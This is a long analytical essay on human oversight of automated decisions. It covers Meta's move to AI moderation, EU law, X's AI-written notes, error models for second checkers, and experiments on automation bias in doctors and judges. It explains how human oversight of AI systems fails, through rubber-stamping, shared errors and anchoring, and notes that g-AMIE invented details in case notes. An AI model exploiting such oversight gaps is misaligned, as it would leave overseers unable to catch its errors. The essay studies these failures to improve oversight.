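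Posts that wrongly get a low score are harder to catch at this stage. Meta left up a Polish post that encouraged transgender people to kill themselves. The post had the words "curtains that hang themselves" over a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. Meta's software, which also decides what reviewers see first, did not detect the meaning.

Auditors can find such cases by drawing a random sample of the software's decisions, including decisions to do nothing, and checking them by hand. This is the only way to estimate how often the software is wrong about posts that nobody reported or appealed. But it doesn't help users whose posts are outside the sample, and finding rare errors requires large samples. If one in 1,000 of the posts left up breaks a rule, a random sample of 5,000 of them will contain about five violations, and perhaps none in Urdu. A company needs a separate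 sample of Urdu posts to learn how its software performs in that language.

Meta also runs a more targeted check, called HIPO, which ranks removed posts by how likely the removal is to be a mistake and how serious that mistake would be, then sends the highest-ranked posts to reviewers. This should find more mistakes per hour than random sampling, but it relies on software to identify mistakes made by software or people. When Meta wrongly removed an Indian newspaper's Urdu report about the Taliban, the post waited in the HIPO queue without review. Meta told the Oversight Board that other posts had higher priority scores and that the number of Urdu-speaking reviewers also contributed to the delay. The Board asked Meta to increase HIPO's capacity in all languages and to measure how accurately reviewers apply the exception for news reporting.

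Users who appeal can give the reviewer context that the post lacks. After a recommendation from Meta's Oversight Board, the company began to let users explain what they had meant. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules, and eight in ten of the people appealing used the new option. Of those, a third said the post was a joke and a fifth said they had wanted to raise awareness.

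A company of Meta's size can afford to have people read all seven million of these appeals at one minute each. That would take about 117,000 hours, or the work of some 780 people who each review for 150 hours a month. But one minute isn't enough to watch a ten-minute speech, and at ten minutes per appeal the company would need about 7,800 people for this one policy. Appeals also don't cover users who give up, and they help little when the company quietly shows a post to fewer people, because the user may not know there is anything to appeal.

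The people who write the rules and set the thresholds can correct mistakes that affect millions of posts, as Meta did when it published its awareness-raising exception in December 2023, but they can't tell whether a reviewer has misread a particular video. AI has also started to take over some of this work. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (WYSU, May 2025) described Meta's plan to automate the reviews in which staff assessed whether new features could harm minors, violate privacy or spread misleading content.

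### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the EU's main law on online platforms, allows companies to remove posts automatically. Its main requirement for human involvement applies to appeals.

Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must generally give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the rule and whether the company used automated means to find the post or decide on it. Article 15 requires companies to publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and how often they may be wrong, and the largest platforms must break these down by EU language. The Act doesn't prescribe one method of measuring error, so two platforms can publish the same figure but have measured error differently.

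Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge. Article 20 requires suitably qualified people to supervise the decisions on these complaints, and forbids platforms from using software alone to make them. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Under Article 21, a user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This body can't impose a binding decision as a court can, but it costs the user much less.

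How much this protects users depends on whether "supervision" means that a person considers each complaint or, more loosely, that qualified staff monitor a system that handles most complaints and intervene when they see a problem. The looser reading would let a company decide far more complaints, and good staff might find patterns, like the one in the Colombian cartoon case, that someone reviewing one case at a time would miss. However, a user whose post was removed automatically could also have their complaint decided automatically, as in the Al-Shifa case.

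Other European laws involve people at different stages of moderation. The terrorist content regulation generally gives platforms one hour to remove a post after an official order, and calls for human oversight and verification when platforms use their own technical tools to find such material. The Copyright Directive gives users a right to human review when a platform blocks their uploads. The European Media Freedom Act requires large platforms to give news organisations reasons before restricting their posts, and normally 24 hours to reply. An outlet like the one in Pakistan would gain most from this last rule, because it could explain that it was reporting on a speech before the platform restricted the video. The AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which do not include content moderation.

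European law also limits automation when users ask for help. Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a law firm's guide to the Act, explains that companies must let users choose a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools. Meta now has an AI support assistant that tells users why the company removed a post and how to appeal, but in the EU the assistant can't be the only way to contact Meta.

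### What the Board and civil society ask for

The Santa Clara Principles, which civil-society groups relaunched in 2021 after an international consultation, go further than the Act on removals. They ask companies to remove content automatically only when there is "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes", even if a person also reviews the result. This is sensible because a tired reviewer may simply approve a bad classifier's output. The Santa Clara Principles consultation report adds that the Principles' minimum standards for appeals emphasise human review.

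EFF, a digital-rights organisation that supports the principles, wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly. It also recommends that companies regularly audit their software for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data, and hold outside contractors to the same standards. It asks lawmakers not to pass laws that in effect force companies to automate. The one-hour deadline for terrorist content seems to do this, since few companies could meet it at night without software.

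The Oversight Board insists less on human moderators. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, calls for independent oversight whether people or AI systems moderate. They want Meta to audit how its models actually perform, have people help retrain them, and publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. On this view, a company could justify using very few front-line reviewers if outsiders could verify that its software worked. The Board would presumably be one of those outsiders, so it has a stake in the argument, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the checking.

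### Fewer reviewers in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and use automation less. Its software would search mainly for illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. Meta said it wanted to make fewer mistakes.

The company later changed its approach to automation but kept the same stated aim. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for moderation. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had found, and worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta said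 it would deploy each system once it consistently performed better than current methods.

These results are impressive, but they mostly concern scams, impersonation and solicitation. Whether a shop is fake doesn't depend on the political situation. The tests Meta described don't show how well the new systems would handle a speech about hanging generals, the kind of case where its own reviewers disagreed.

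According to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta by June 2026, and the company planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. An insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a quick rollout. Meta rejects the criticism.

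Both accounts could be true. If people make mistakes in 100 of every 1,000 decisions, a model with 13% fewer errors would still make 87, which at Meta's scale would affect a great many harmless posts. An average can also improve while one language or region gets worse, and Meta's two figures don't show whether that has happened. Meta trained its current models partly on decisions that people made in appeals. If people decide fewer cases, the company will have fewer recent examples of how people interpret new slang or a new conflict when it trains later models.

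Outside contractors were the first to lose work. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied moderators to Meta. Meta also cut 8,000 of its own jobs in May, some in the teams that deal with hate speech and disinformation. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that such cuts do the most harm in countries where online abuse has already led to offline persecution. Meta says people will still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Its examples don't include ordinary appeals over a single post, although in the EU the company can't leave those to software alone.

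In the summer of 2025, TikTok's moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to replace about 150 of them with AI and contractors. In August, the company put hundreds of moderation jobs in London at risk. TikTok said that automation already accounted for more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. The moderators' union in Britain replied that the AI systems were not ready for the work.

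### AI-written notes on X

X, formerly Twitter, shows short corrections called Community Notes under misleading posts. Volunteers wrote all of them until July 2025, when X began a pilot that lets AI programs write notes too. Only people can rate the notes, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

X publishes the method it uses to measure this. In simplified form, it predicts how a user *u* will rate a note *n*:

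rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is how generous the user generally is. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software infers from past ratings. The term *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and X shows the note if *i*ₙ is high enough. If only one political camp likes a note, the viewpoint term explains most of its good ratings and *i*ₙ stays low.

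People therefore decide which notes X publishes, and many of them must approve each one, so one careless reviewer can't easily let an error through. The main limit is the raters' time, because an AI program can write notes far faster than volunteers can check their sources. A fluent note with a plausible link may also win approval across political camps and still be wrong. And a misleading post goes uncorrected while its note waits for ratings.

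### The case for automation and the case for people

There are too many posts to moderate without some automation, and a correct decision about a live-streamed attack or a scam is almost useless if it comes two days later. EFF, which is otherwise critical of automated moderation, considers its main benefit to be sparing moderators, who are often poorly paid, from horrific material that can devastate their mental health. It adds that the people who train the models face similar material. Workers can also stop seeing this material because they lose their jobs. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators, who label content to train AI, lost theirs when Meta ended a contract in February.

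The usual argument for human review is that people understand context. Much of the evidence for it, including the breast cancer picture and the Polish post, comes from classifiers older than today's language models, which are much better at reading text in images and recognising metaphors. Some of these examples will probably stop supporting this argument, if they haven't already.

Human reviewers also aren't always allowed to use their understanding of context. In the case of the wrongly removed news report, Meta told the Oversight Board that it preferred reviewers not to infer a user's intent, because this reduced subjectivity and bias and allowed the company to work at scale. If intent was unclear, the default was to remove the post. A reviewer who follows such instructions does roughly what a classifier does, but more slowly. The experts who cleared the Pakistani speech were allowed to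 consider what the politician meant and had time to do so. This suggests that a company would do better with fewer reviewers who have more time and discretion than with many who must decide in under a minute, provided that the software sends them the right cases.

### Software that scores moderators

Companies also use software to supervise the moderators. In 2019, people who moderated Facebook for a contractor in Phoenix told the journalist Casey Newton that auditors rechecked a sample of their decisions to produce an accuracy score, with a target of 95%. A moderator who correctly removed a post but chose the wrong reason lost points, and some moderators feared for their jobs whenever their score fell. Moderators also recorded their breaks in a browser extension. In 2022, moderators in Nairobi told Time magazine that managers expected a decision within about 50 seconds.

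Some measurement of reviewers' work is necessary. Without it, Meta couldn't find out how well reviewers apply the exception for news, as the Board asked it to do after the Taliban case. Measurement also protects users from careless or prejudiced moderators.

But the score measures agreement with an auditor. Volunteer moderators on Reddit disagree on one case in seven, so a 95% target may require more agreement than the rules can produce, at least on difficult posts. This gives moderators a reason to guess what the auditor will decide, much as a Chinese judge has a reason to choose the typical sentence. If an auditor had sampled both decisions on the Pakistani speech, one of the two reviewers would have lost points. A reviewer who watched all ten minutes before deciding would also have missed the speed target.

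## Theory of what a second checker adds

A second checker can correct some of the first one's mistakes, but it also makes its own and can't correct cases it never sees. Whether it reduces errors overall depends on figures that organisations rarely publish, so the two examples below use invented numbers. In one, people check software that moderates posts, and in the other, software checks clinicians.

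### People checking software

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them, or 10,000, break its rules. A classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts. It flags 18,900 posts, of which 9,000 are violations and 9,900 are innocent, so its precision is 47.6%.

If a reviewer then looks at every flag and confirms 85% of the correct ones and 10% of the false ones, the platform removes 8,640 posts and precision rises to 88.5%. If a busy reviewer instead approves half of the flags without looking and checks the other half with the same accuracy, precision is only 60.5%.

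These figures assume that the reviewer's errors are independent of the classifier's, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge an innocent post if the classifier also misjudged it. This is often unrealistic, because classifiers tend to flag innocent posts that look like violations, such as a news report that quotes a threat, and people tend to misjudge the same posts. A careful reviewer who wrongly condemns 10% of ordinary innocent posts might confirm half of the classifier's false flags. Precision would then be 60.7%, about the same as with the reviewer who doesn't look at half of the posts.

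| Reviewer | Violations removed | Innocent posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| Checks every flag, with independent errors | 7,650 | 990 | 88.5% |
| Approves half of the flags unseen | 8,325 | 5,445 | 60.5% |
| Checks every flag, but shares the classifier's mistakes | 7,650 | 4,950 | 60.7% |

Compared with the classifier alone, even the best of these reviewers puts back 1,350 real violations while saving 8,910 innocent posts. The review is worthwhile unless leaving up a violation does more than 6.6 times as much harm as removing an innocent post. The harm may well be that great for a live-streamed attack, in which case the platform would do better to remove the video first and review it afterwards.

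None of these reviewers sees the 1,000 violations that the classifier missed. Those violations are among 981,100 unflagged posts, and someone reading these posts at one a minute would find a violation about every 16 hours.

### Software checking people

Suppose clinicians see 1,000 patients and make an error in 100 of the visits. The software correctly flags 80 of these errors and wrongly flags 90 of the other visits. The clinicians accept half of the correct alerts and a fifth of the wrong ones. If every wrong alert they accept turns a sound decision into an error, the alerts remove 40 errors and add 18, leaving 78 instead of 100.

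The clinicians get this benefit only because they can partly tell good alerts from bad. If they accepted half of each kind, they would correct 40 errors and introduce 45. If the clinic made them obey every alert, they would correct 80 and introduce 90, so giving this software more authority would make care worse.

More generally, let *a* be the share of correct alerts that clinicians accept and *c* the share of wrong ones. The alerts reduce the number of errors if:

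*a* / *c* > (1 − precision) / precision

In the example, precision is 80/170, or 47%, so for the alerts to reduce errors, clinicians must be more than 1.125 times as likely to accept a correct alert as a wrong one. They are 2.5 times as likely. With the same software and acceptance rates, a clinic where only 40 visits in 1,000 contained an error would get 32 correct alerts and 96 wrong ones. The required ratio would rise to 3, and the alerts would remove 16 errors and cause about 19. An arrangement that helps in one clinic can therefore do harm in another where clinicians make fewer errors.

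The formula counts all errors equally. If a wrong alert usually leads to an unnecessary blood test and a correct one sometimes saves a life, it makes sense for clinicians to accept more of the wrong ones. But trials suggest that clinicians often filter AI advice poorly.

### Shared information and shared mistakes

A second opinion is worth most when the two checkers rely on different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A physician and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance that the patient has the disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI system repeated half of the physician's false alarms, the chance would be only about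 9%.

Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI system's information that the person already has. People tend to treat overlapping sources as independent, which economists call correlation neglect. For example, a doctor averages four equally reliable measurements, and the software accurately reports back the only one of the four it has access to. If the doctor treats this as a fifth measurement, one reading counts twice, and the expected squared error is 12% higher than if the doctor had ignored the report.

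AI advice helps only if the value of the new information in it exceeds the damage from misusing the advice. In Amin and colleagues' model, people who ignore the overlap between the AI system's information and their own still benefit from advice when there is little overlap. With moderate overlap, a weak AI system makes their decisions worse, and only a much stronger one improves them. When overlap is high, it is best to let the person decide alone until the AI system is good enough to decide alone. A better AI system doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If it draws on the same records, it will pick up new and familiar information in roughly the same proportions as before. Access to a new source, such as a sensor, can reduce the overlap.

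The model also implies that if AI systems keep improving and people don't learn to use them better, the AI system alone will eventually be more accurate on average than the person it advises. A court might still want a judge to decide, for example because the defendant has a right to an explanation.

Penda's AI Consult reads what the clinician types, so its information overlaps heavily with the clinician's. It can't detect a symptom the clinician failed to record, though it can contribute medical knowledge the clinician lacks. It can also catch slips, a benefit that Amin and colleagues' model leaves out by assuming that people fully use the information they have. A tired doctor may type an extra zero in a dose, and software with the same information can detect the error. Overlap is therefore a bigger problem for difficult judgments than for careless mistakes.

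Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study people who don't know exactly how accurate an AI system is, which is the normal situation after a vendor releases a new version. They ask when such a person can be sure of gaining from the system's estimates. If the two tend to err in opposite directions, it is enough that the AI system's estimates have some minimum relation to the truth. If they tend to err in the same direction, a person whose own estimates are well calibrated can be sure of a gain only if:

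*γ* < *δ* × *e*

Here *γ* is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI system's (a measure of how far they rise and fall together), *δ* is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI system's estimates and the truth, and *e* is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. If *e* is a fifth, *γ* must be less than a fifth of *δ*. More accurate people have a smaller *e*, so an expert can tolerate very little shared error. The condition is much weaker for someone who knows exactly how the system performs, because they can benefit from any information from the system that they don't already have. A good record of the system's past mistakes is therefore valuable to its supervisor.

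Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. On a forecasting benchmark with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.22. The researchers also tried prompts that told the model, for instance, to argue against the obvious answer. Several reduced the correlation, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made it negative. Some correlation is probably unavoidable in forecasting, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Still, asking a model to disagree seems an unreliable way to get an independent opinion.

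Errors also become correlated when the supervisor sees the first answer and anchors on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) discusses Wu and Lin's suggestion that Shanghai's judges form an opinion before consulting the software. This won't help if the judge and the software rely on the same incomplete file, and it uses up much of the time the software saves.

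### When only departures need reasons

A supervisor with independent information may still not act on it if disagreeing has a downside. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models decisions such as a judge's choice to release or detain a defendant after software has made a recommendation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that detaining a harmless defendant does one unit of harm and releasing a defendant who then commits a crime does four. If *p* is the probability of a crime, release is better when 4*p* < 1 − *p*, which means *p* is below 20%.

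Now suppose the software recommends detention, and the judge expects to suffer another five units of harm, in criticism and career damage, if they release the defendant anyway and a crime follows. The judge will release only if 9*p* < 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be below 10%. If the judge puts the risk at 15% after taking the recommendation into account, the defendant will stay in jail even though the judge believes release would be better.

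A duty to explain departures has a similar effect even if no crime follows. If the burden of writing each explanation is half a unit for the judge, the threshold also falls to 10%. Sterz and colleagues likewise expect that people who must report an override may leave a bad output alone if they doubt they can explain the change. Chinese judges who receive deviation alerts are in this position.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people follow recommendations more often when they stand to lose more by departing from them, and that they then make less use of what only they know. In some settings, any recommendation policy leads to worse decisions than no recommendations. If people follow one recommendation too readily, the software can give it less often. It can also give no recommendation when it is unsure, so that people are free to use their own judgment in borderline cases.

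However, there is a reasonable case for making people justify overrides. The judge in this model uses all the available information correctly, so any pressure to agree with the software makes decisions worse. Real people may override good advice because they are overconfident or prejudiced, and having to give reasons could stop some of them. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can also make people more attentive. An organisation could keep much of this benefit by requiring reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the supervisor agreed with the software. Overriding would then require no more writing than agreeing.

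### Green's argument

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, is probably the most influential critic of human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some, such as the EU's data protection law, limit decisions made by software alone, while others, such as a Canadian directive, stress that officials need to use their own discretion. Green argues that people can't do what such policies require of them. In later comments on Google's spam filter, summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he pointed out that reviewers have many cases and little time, and that people may also be bad at these decisions.

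If this is right, the policies also give the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools. An agency could hardly defend the classifier in the first example, which was wrong in more than half of the cases it flagged. But if a person approves each flag, the agency can say that a human makes the final decision. The reviewer who approves half of the flags without looking at them would still leave 5,445 people with a wrong decision, and the agency and its vendor could blame that reviewer. A check that removes some errors can therefore increase the total if it leads an agency to adopt a tool that it would otherwise have rejected.

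Green would replace this reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. A court that wanted to use software to draft rulings, as the court in Shenzhen does, would need to show that judges with a realistic caseload notice mistakes in the drafts.

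Green's proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, since the agency chooses the tool and can pay for the tests. But democratic approval is slow, and vendors may replace a model several times before a review of the first version is finished. The public may also approve a bad tool because it is cheap. Rejecting an algorithm leaves the decision to people, who make mistakes too, so a fair review would compare the tool with the officials it would assist. The proposal concerns governments, so it wouldn't cover Meta.

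### Replies to Green

Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but consider the evidence mixed, because in some studies people did find the errors of automated systems. In response, they ask what an overseer needs to succeed, and they set out the four conditions for an effective overseer that Faas and colleagues use. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so an organisation needs to ask whether its overseers are effective enough for the risks involved.

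These conditions help identify arrangements that only look like oversight. An overseer has no power if the stop button doesn't work or the organisation routinely ignores objections. An overseer with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not have enough knowledge, or even enough time to press the button. An HR manager whose job is to hire the best candidates may have the wrong incentives for checking the same hiring process for unfairness.

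Sterz and colleagues also argue that anyone with enough power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the result. It follows that an overseer who lacks one of these is not responsible, and the organisation that appointed them shouldn't be able to shift the blame to them. This answers part of Green's objection, although Sterz and colleagues warn against using their account to define legal responsibility.

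Gaube and colleagues offered a more practical reply in their 2026 framework. They judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a person in place is not enough. They also distinguish three goals for an overseer, in order of increasing difficulty: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two outperform either alone. A policy that promises the third but provides only enough staff for the first will disappoint people, as Green predicts.

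Like Baum and Laux, Gaube and colleagues would add people to look for faults across many cases. They would also have others enforce rules and contracts. However, adding supervisors doesn't always improve oversight. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

Choosing what to check can also make better use of limited time. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, people overseeing an AI grader preferred to look for its typical mistakes, check borderline marks, or concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two approaches could well find more errors than checking everything in a hurry. The third may keep people motivated, but easy answers probably need the least checking.

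Gaube and colleagues concede Green's points that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and that effective oversight may be beyond human ability in some settings. They also call for ways to evaluate whether oversight works, which is close to Green's demand for evidence before an agency adopts a tool. The main difference is that Green wants the public to be able to refuse the tool if that evidence is missing.

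One way to get such evidence is to plant known errors among the cases people review. Of 200 falsely flagged posts, the independent reviewer in the first example would clear about 180, and the reviewer who approves half of the flags without looking would clear about 90. The reviewers would need to work at their normal speed and not know which posts were planted.

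## Laboratory experiments on people who judge with AI advice

Laboratory researchers usually measure automation bias by planting errors among correct advice and counting how often people follow them. A few experiments instead use an AI system's own mistakes, and this choice affects which remedies seem to work.

### Radiologists who see a wrong rating

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists thought an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the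 most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

These gaps probably overstate the harm. Every image came with a suggestion, so part of each gap is the help radiologists got from correct suggestions. The experiment didn't test how they would have rated the 12 difficult images without suggestions.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Automation bias in action*. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system's mistakes were real, but the researchers chose many images that it had got wrong, including 14 cancers that it missed. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it.

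Wrong advice had the opposite effect on 14 images of healthy women that the system had flagged. Readers correctly cleared 21% of them without AI and 39% with it. The system shows a suspicion score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers. In an example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the marks on a healthy woman's images scored between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on these images without AI, but only two did so with it.

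The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* attributes the missed cancers to this drop, but the drop was only about 6%, while the detection rate nearly halved. Many readers probably saw the suspicious area and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it.

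Taib and colleagues want vendors to reduce missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They also want vendors to avoid showing more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but add marks, so vendors would need a more accurate model to meet both aims.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw a language model's estimates of cancer risk, some of which were wrong. The wrong estimates had no significant effect on the accuracy of the trainees' BI-RADS ratings, but they led to worse decisions about how to manage patients. In 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly, trainees still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

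### Doctors with advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of whether bad AI advice misleads doctors who have been trained to use AI. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

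The doctors who received flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the doctors lost nothing on the three cases with sound advice, they lost about 28 points on the other three. They were evidently still vulnerable after their training. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

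AI advice can do more good than harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites sources for its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

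In 171 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, and doctors switched to the right answer in 110 of them (64%). In another 48, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and doctors accepted CORA's wrong answer in 17 (35%). Like the clinicians in the theoretical example, they could partly tell good advice from bad.

But these numbers also imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions. A doctor who copied every answer would have done better than the doctors who used their judgment. These doctors lost 61 correct answers by rejecting good advice and 17 by accepting bad advice, though not all errors are equally serious. The study's title nevertheless emphasises false reliance.

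The researchers also asked the doctors whether CORA's citations supported its answer:

| Doctor's view of the citations | Accepted CORA's answer when CORA was right and the doctor was wrong | Accepted CORA's answer when CORA was wrong and the doctor was right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

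Doctors who thought a citation supported the answer hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. Giving weight to the citations was still reasonable, because on questions that three doctors had rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support and 66% when they didn't. We can't tell from the table whether citations caused the switches, because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A doctor who already doubted their own answer may have been quicker to see support for CORA's.

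### Physicians who review an AI system's consultations

The doctors in these experiments did the work themselves and used AI for advice. Google tested an arrangement in which AI does most of the work and a physician checks it later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second program screens each message for such advice before the patient sees it. g-AMIE then writes a case note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. An experienced physician reads the note and the transcript, edits the text, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

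Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. They performed each scenario with the AI system g-AMIE, a less experienced physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all working under the same restrictions. The leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios with g-AMIE, 63.3% with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 53.3% with the less experienced physicians.

Supervising physicians accepted 93.3% of the messages drafted by the AI system g-AMIE and the same share of those drafted by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, sometimes after editing them. The physicians didn't know who or what had written each draft, so special trust in machines can't explain the result. They may have approved most drafts that looked competent. An approval rate is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the work or of the checking.

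The supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The less experienced physicians' drafts had more errors to correct, and edits improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios. Independent physicians considered the supervisor's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's scenarios. Their most common objection was that the supervisor had not edited the notes properly.

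This may be a little unfair to the supervisors. They consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, and many of their edits shortened its long notes, which a rater who values completeness could count against them. They also complained that they couldn't contact patients directly. Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, though supervisors found it mentally demanding. Since the researchers didn't plant errors, the experiment can't show what share of dangerous mistakes a supervisor would catch.

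### Risk scores and toxic comments

Ben Green's doubts about human oversight rest partly on his own experiments. In 2019 he and Yiling Chen recruited people online, showed them short profiles of defendants, and asked them to predict the risk of releasing each one before trial. The participants' predictions were less accurate than a risk score, even when they could see the score, and they judged the score's accuracy poorly. Seeing the score also led to higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. Gaube and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that oversight can introduce errors and biases of its own.

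Judges have more training than these participants, but they can also react unevenly to a score. In a 2020 experiment by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan, 340 judges read about a fictional drug case. Information about the defendant's risk made them less likely to choose prison for a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to choose it for a relatively poor one. This shows that even an accurate score could affect similar defendants differently, though the experiment didn't test whether judges notice a wrong score.

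Experiments also leave out much of what judges see in court. *Man and machine* points out that a judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo that the software has no record of, but can also be misled by irrelevant details such as a defendant's manner. A written profile removes both this possible advantage over the software and this source of error, so it's unclear whether experiments overstate or understate how well judges perform.

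In a 2020 content moderation experiment, Samuel Carton, Qiaozhu Mei and Paul Resnick showed people comments with a model's verdict on whether each was toxic. Highlighting the words behind the verdict did not significantly change how accurate people were or how often they agreed with the model, though it made the task less tiring. That helps moderators who read abuse all day, but it doesn't help users whose posts the model gets wrong.

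In a 2022 experiment by Vivian Lai and colleagues, people wrote rules instead of checking comments one by one. The rules set out when a model could decide alone, for example when a comment contained certain words. The results suggested that this could make the model's decisions more reliable. The approach suits large platforms, but someone still has to handle the comments that the rules don't cover. Both experiments predate the language models that now do much of Meta's moderation. Today's models can explain their verdicts in full sentences, which may be more persuasive than highlighted words whether or not the verdict is right.

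### Which remedies reduced errors

For *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI system whose rating the researchers had shifted by one category in 30% of cases. The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it first, and changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 when they saw it only after their own reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. These results offer little support for Pesapane's advice that radiologists form an opinion before consulting the software, a practice he calls "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring. Wu and Lin gave Shanghai's judges the same advice.

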